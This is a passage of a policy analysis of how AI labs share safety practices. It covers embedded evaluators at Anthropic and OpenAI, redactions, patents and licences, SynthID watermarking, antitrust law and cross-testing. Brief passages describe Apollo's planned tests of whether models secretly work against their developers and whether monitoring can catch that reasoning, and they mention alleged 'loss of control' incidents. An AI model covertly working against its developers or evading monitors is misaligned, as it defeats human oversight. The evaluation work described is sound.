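The claim that Anthropic has embedded evaluators is true of METR, the only evaluator with this level of access, but much less true of the other organisations Anthropic works with. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

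The comparison with banks is also imperfect, as Anthropic admits, because a lab can choose and dismiss its evaluators, while a bank has no such power over its supervisor. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had already felt this pressure when they investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in August. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

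### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Confidentiality can limit an evaluation, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR and let it interview staff. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

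Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but either would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its business.

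METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing. They wouldn't have known this if the company had published a shorter report of its own.

The access also led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A lab that could veto its evaluators' conclusions might well have removed the one about the threshold.

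It's harder to say how much the finding hurt Anthropic. METR's work also suggested that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This might alarm people worried about safety but appeal to investors. McCandlish also says this project began before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so it is evidence of what deep access can produce, not a result of the September commitment.

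### What OpenAI granted

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It plans to test four claims: that training didn't reward this behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds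 more like technical help than an audit.

Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
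| Information withheld | Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but gives it some control over claims that might be hard to prove any other way.

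In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that only two really seemed able to talk to employees. In a footnote that Mother Jones cites, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

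thezvi considers the four assessors good choices and their projects worthwhile, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI replied to such criticism by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### A matched announcement and a matched practice

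OpenAI matched Anthropic's announcement within a day, but nine weeks later it had adopted only part of the practice. This matters because a lab can get much of the reputational benefit of a promise before doing any of the work. Suppose a pledge is worth 50 to a lab immediately, and the lab will lose 80 if people notice that it has delivered less than it promised. On average, the lab gains from a pledge it doesn't intend to keep as long as the chance that people notice is below 50/80, or about 63 per cent.

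Altman's pledge was unusually easy to check because critics could compare OpenAI's terms directly with the access Anthropic was giving. He had used Anthropic's phrase, "employee-like access", and Anthropic had already started giving METR that kind of access when OpenAI announced its terms.

OpenAI's staff could also cite the pledge. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised more, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support their main complaint, though being fired may have made them judge the company more harshly.

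This doesn't mean Altman was insincere. He may have agreed to the idea before anyone at OpenAI had worked out what protecting the company's secrets would require. Anthropic had trouble with this too, and thezvi thinks that neither company's commitment has fully held up in practice.

Still, this case is better evidence for Amodei's race to the top than his story about recruits, because the promises and their dates are public. Anthropic made a commitment, its largest rival repeated the wording, and a weaker version of the practice followed. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It had signed the White House accord and was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued the company in the same week as its announcement, alleging 80 incidents showing "loss of control". OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood investigate on its premises for six days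 before Amodei proposed anything. Anthropic's example probably influenced the timing and language of the pledge, but OpenAI might have expanded its use of outside evaluators anyway.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, but none of them appears to have announced access like METR's at Anthropic. The accord set no standard for evaluations, so each company could comply with a much narrower review.

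## Ownership and permission: patents, secrecy, licences and antitrust law

A lab may want to use a competitor's safety method but not be free to do so. The competitor might hold a patent on the method, keep important details secret, or forbid customers to use its models for that purpose. Competition law also limits what the two labs can agree to do together. In the accounting condition, these obstacles make up l, the legal and licensing cost. This cost is probably small for a method described in a public paper, but it can be large when the adopter needs the originator's technology or cooperation.

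### What the law protects

| Right | What it protects | What a rival can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patent | An invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in return for publishing how it works | Use a different technique |
| Trade secret | Information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it so | Discover it independently or work it out from the product |
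| Copyright | The wording of a document or program | Express the same ideas in its own words or code |
| Terms of service | Whatever the customer agreed to | Use what it can learn without the service |

A patent is the strongest of these rights because it generally binds even a lab that invented the same method independently. But someone who patents a training method would have trouble showing what happened inside a rival's training run, though a watermark leaves more evidence. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas that merely run on a computer, so a sentence added to a training prompt might not qualify.

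The possibility of a patent can create uncertainty even when nobody has one. Wichers and colleagues put inoculation prompting online in October 2025. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent, and the patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. Competitors might therefore not learn of an application filed on the last possible day until April 2028. A cautious lawyer couldn't yet rule one out, although this timing doesn't suggest that anyone applied.

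OpenAI said in 2024 that it would use its patents only defensively. The promise applies as long as the other party doesn't make claims against OpenAI, help others to do so, or harm the company or its users. A competitor's lawyer might worry about how broadly OpenAI would read "harm". The pledge covers OpenAI's patents in general, so it doesn't show how many of them concern alignment.

No one has proven that patents deter labs from adopting each other's safety methods, but a lab that dropped a method on legal advice would have little reason to announce it. DeepSeek and Google both credited Anthropic in print when they adapted constitutional AI. American courts can triple the damages against a company that knowingly infringes a patent, so a lab that feared a lawsuit would probably have been more discreet, though the researchers may not have asked a lawyer.

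Copyright matters even less for this method, because it doesn't protect the idea of training a model on written principles. OpenAI released its Model Spec under the Creative Commons CC0 dedication in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with its new constitution in January 2026, so a rival may copy either document word for word without asking. CC0 doesn't waive patents or trademarks, though, and neither document contains the training data or code a lab would need to make a model follow it.

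### The difficulty of selling a secret

A lab could keep a safety method secret and sell it to competitors. But as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't tell what information is worth until the seller discloses it, and after that the buyer has no need to pay.

Suppose a secret method would be worth $40 million to a rival if it works, and the rival thinks there is a 64 per cent chance that it does. The rival will offer at most $25.6 million. If the originator knows that the method works but wants $30 million to make up for losing its lead, they won't make a deal, although both would gain from a sale at $35 million. An originator whose method didn't work would accept $25.6 million, which gives the rival a reason to offer even less.

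A patent partly solves this problem, because the originator can disclose the method and still charge for it. A confidentiality agreement can also help, but a lab already working on something similar may refuse to sign one for fear that the originator will later accuse it of theft. The originator could instead demonstrate the result without explaining the method. For example, a rival could have learned from Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge how hard its classifiers were to break, without reading the paper.

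### Why an originator may give a method away

Labs often publish safety methods free of charge. Researchers like to publish, so letting them do so may help a lab hire. If a lab's method becomes the standard, regulators may also write rules that the lab already follows. An accident at one lab could bring lawsuits or strict new laws for all of them, so each lab benefits when the others are safer.

If the method is costly to use, the originator has another reason to share it. In the original two-lab game, a lab loses $190 million if it adopts the method alone but gains $40 million if its rival adopts it too. The rival's adoption is therefore worth $230 million to the first lab, and charging a fee would make that adoption less likely. But giving the method away isn't enough, because the rival in that game refused even with a legal cost of zero.

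The incentives differ for a method that improves the product, because the lab that developed it loses the extra sales it brings once a rival copies it. A lab that cared only about profit would publish the methods that cost money to use and hide the ones that make money, so rivals would mainly get free access to the methods they least wanted.

### When a method needs the rival's model

Labs' terms of service often forbid customers to use a model to build a competing one. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred using its models' output for this purpose, and Anthropic and Google had similar restrictions. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its output.

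Such terms don't prevent a lab from following a published procedure by writing its own constitution, generating its own examples and having its own model judge them. They become an obstacle when the method needs the originator's model, for example if a lab wanted to have Claude score its model's answers during training or to fine-tune on refusals written by Claude. Whether a lab could use Claude only to grade a safety test after training might depend on how the contract defines development.

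The loss may be smaller than it looks, because Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a lab may do better with its own safety data, as long as its model is good enough to write the examples.

A lab that restricts competitors' access to its model can also make an exception for safety testing, and it decides how far that exception goes. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used it in ways that broke Anthropic's terms. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

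Terms of service are harder to enforce against a company in another country that hides its identity. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) by Chinese labs, which used deceptive techniques to get access. The article also notes that the stronger model's safeguards don't reliably transfer to the copy along with its abilities. A lab can therefore gain much of a rival model's ability without adopting the methods that make it safe.

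### SynthID

OpenAI has adopted SynthID, a technology that its rival Google still controls. Since 2024, OpenAI has also attached C2PA metadata to its images, which works like a signed label that can record a picture's origin and edits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded C2PA in 2021, and it had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026.

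Resizing a picture or uploading it to a website may accidentally remove this label. SynthID instead makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can recognise. Google trained one neural network to add the mark and another to find it. The watermark is harder to lose but carries less information than a label, so OpenAI uses both.

A text watermark has to affect the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Google DeepMind published a version of SynthID for text in 2024. In a simplified form of the method, the language model draws two candidates for each token. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a seemingly random score of 0 or 1. The model uses the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

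Ordinary text has an average score of about 0.5. If the two candidates are usually different, watermarked text has an average of about 0.75, because both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time. In a passage of 200 tokens, the typical variation due to chance is

0.5 / √200 ≈ 0.035

so a detector with the key sees a gap about seven times as large as chance would usually produce. The signal is weaker when only one word will do, as in a quotation, because both candidates are then the same.

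OpenAI's agreement with Google in May 2026 covered only images. Extensions followed in July for audio and in October for text in the EU. The Next Web describes the May agreement as the first use of SynthID in a major rival's outputs.

OpenAI could have continued with its own watermarks. It had already used visible ones in Sora, its video generator, and an audio one in Voice Engine, its speech generator. A lab with a strong not-invented-here bias would probably have developed these further. OpenAI says it researched watermarking for some time before adopting Google's system, but it hasn't published a comparison of that system with its own.

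Watermarking probably did little harm to OpenAI's products. A watermark on a finished picture doesn't make the model worse at reasoning or coding, and OpenAI already had a step for attaching metadata. For text, Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had tried its watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found that users rated them about as highly as unmarked ones.

Legal duties may have mattered too, but OpenAI cites the law only for text. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form, using methods that are "interoperable" as far as feasible. California's SB 942, the state's AI content watermarking statute (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. California had set the law to take effect on 2 August 2026,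 two days after OpenAI extended SynthID to audio. The timing suggests that the law at least affected the schedule.

According to Saxena, a draft federal law would override parts of California's SB 942 for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. If the draft became law, a lab that used watermarks only to comply with SB 942 could drop them in California, but OpenAI would still need to mark content in Europe.

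### Network effects and dependence

A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A watermark could work this way, because a website is more likely to install a detector that recognises pictures from several labs.

Suppose a social network would gain $10 million a year from identifying every AI-generated picture, and proportionally less from identifying only some. Each detector costs $3.5 million a year to run. If lab A makes 30 per cent of the pictures, a detector for its watermark is worth $3 million a year, so the network won't install it. If lab B makes 40 per cent, a detector for its watermark is worth $4 million, so the network will install that one. A single detector that worked for both labs' pictures would be worth $7 million and cost the same to run, so the network would install it and identify A's pictures too.

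The public would benefit because the absence of a mark would be better evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose half of the pictures a person sees are AI-generated and the detector finds a mark on 40 per cent of those. A picture with no detected mark then has a 37.5 per cent chance of being AI-generated. If the detector finds marks on 70 per cent, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Most of this benefit is an externality.

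So far OpenAI has realised only part of the network effect. Its public tool looks for OpenAI's own SynthID watermarks, and OpenAI's help page *C2PA nas imagens do ChatGPT* says the tool can confirm only whether OpenAI's products generated an image. Someone with an unknown picture would still need to check elsewhere for Google's mark. OpenAI said in May that it aimed to support verification across platforms in the coming months, and in July it began letting other companies build its checks into their own software. A shared watermark is much more valuable if those companies can also use a shared detector.

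Adoption also makes OpenAI dependent on a competitor. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, but Google develops SynthID and knows most about its weaknesses. If someone found a reliable way to remove the watermark, OpenAI might have to wait for Google to fix the flaw. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the agreement's price, its length or the consequences if Google ends it.

A lab can include this risk in l. If the chance of Google withdrawing were 10 per cent each year and a replacement cost $20 million, the expected cost would be $2 million a year. The replacement would not work on older pictures, so OpenAI would also need access to the old detector. Keeping the C2PA metadata reduces the risk, because OpenAI would still have one working system.

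Google benefits even if OpenAI pays nothing, because each additional lab that uses SynthID makes websites and regulators more likely to treat it as the standard. This may be why Google was willing to supply a competitor, although the benefit doesn't depend on either company having planned it.

### Sharing a technique and slowing down together

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose Anthropic explains to OpenAI how to build a cheaper safety filter. Both companies can still release whatever they like, and OpenAI may compete more strongly because its costs have fallen. But if the two companies agree to delay their next models by six weeks, customers have to wait for products they would have had sooner under competition.

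Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives some protection to joint research, would cover such an agreement only in part.

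Public safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and companies can't defend an agreement by claiming the opposite. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition made AI development dangerous would be making a similar claim.

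Antitrust law could therefore block the agreement that would help most in the version of the two-lab game where each lab wants to adopt only if the other does. A contract could assure each lab that the other will adopt. But if the contract also brought a 30 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing each lab $1 billion, each lab's expected legal cost would be $300 million, more than the $260 million it would gain from joint adoption, so neither would sign. The legal figures are invented, but successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

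A lab can still slow down alone. Anthropic's six-week delay needed no agreement with a rival, so it didn't raise this problem.

### Whether labs need an exemption

Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing labs coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one, at least at first. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, quotes him as saying on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks. He pointed out that airlines also help each other with safety.

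The two companies may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can share safety information without agreeing to do less, as when airlines tell each other about a faulty part but don't agree to cut flights. Lehane gave no details of the work with Anthropic and Google, so outsiders can't tell whether it went beyond sharing safety information. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

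Regulators have been more sympathetic to labs sharing information than to exempting them from antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, saying he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the labs were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited labs with a specific concern to discuss it. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the division, said legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

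Some critics doubt the labs' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading labs keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. However, a slowdown by the leading labs alone would help smaller labs catch up.

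The best evidence that antitrust law already discourages cooperation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They hadn't discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that employees of leading labs often blame their companies' lawyers, off the record, for the lack of cooperation.

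It's hard to know how much weight to give this. The Just Security article recommends legislation that its writers helped to develop, and a lab that would rather not help its competitors could use legal risk as an excuse. But the companies have an obvious interest in stopping distillation of their own models, so if they avoided discussing even that, their fear of antitrust law was probably real.

Government guidance could reduce the fear of antitrust liability without a new law. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which left lawyers with less to rely on. In 2014 the two agencies had said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement would suit sharing a safety technique, but Mondaq notes that the 2014 model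 doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Guidance also wouldn't stop private companies from suing.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill to protect some cooperation between AI companies. Its text covers both information sharing and joint delays, although the Bloomberg report describes it as an exemption for sharing information.

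Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith to reduce a listed risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI for the same purpose. They would not need approval for such an agreement, but would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The listed risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and the theft or distillation of models by countries such as China. An exchange about Constitutional Classifiers would easily qualify, since the classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping to make weapons. An exchange about SynthID probably wouldn't qualify if its purpose were to identify ordinary fake photographs, but it may not need to, because watermarking a picture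 doesn't restrict competition.

If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. This might be hard for a lab that also saved money by delaying an expensive training run. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies' motives were good.

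Google supported the bill. In a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), a Google executive said the bill would give the industry "clear rules of the road" for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards and benchmarks. He was describing the bill's provisions on sharing information, so his statement doesn't show that Google wanted to agree on delays.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists it as S. 5105, before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its supporters also tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg's source said on 15 September that the defence bill already included it. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill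 earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption may not have lasted.

The House passed a version of the defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still proposing additions to the bill in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the exemption doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

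### Testing each other's models

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two labs had nearly agreed to test each other's models. Under the terms reported in Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026), each lab would have accessed the other's commercial models through their programming interfaces to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would have kept the other's data from the tests.

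Reports differ on whether the labs abandoned the deal. Rai describes the talks as continuing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's account that the labs reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The Information's summary places the idea in the recent past, which fits the podcast's account better. The labs don't appear to have announced a signed agreement.

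Ehsan suggests that the labs feared exposing trade secrets and making distillation easier. The promise not to keep data looks like a response to the fear of distillation, but Ehsan has no inside evidence for either motive. The deal covered models that customers could already use, so a tester would have learned less than someone with access to unreleased models or internal documents.

Legal liability could also discourage a lab from letting a rival look for problems in its models. Elon Musk argued that if a rival warned a lab about a danger and the lab released the model anyway, the lab's liability "would be enormous". That risk also gives a lab that has received a warning a good reason to act on it.

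Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, so the obstacles don't always prevent it. A single exercise is easier to agree to than a binding contract, since either lab can decline to repeat it.

Antitrust law is unlikely to be the main obstacle to tests of this kind, because each lab would still decide for itself when to release a model. It would become a serious obstacle if each lab also agreed to hold back any model the other considered unsafe. The Banks-Schiff bill would require the labs to notify the Justice Department before they began such a joint limit on release.
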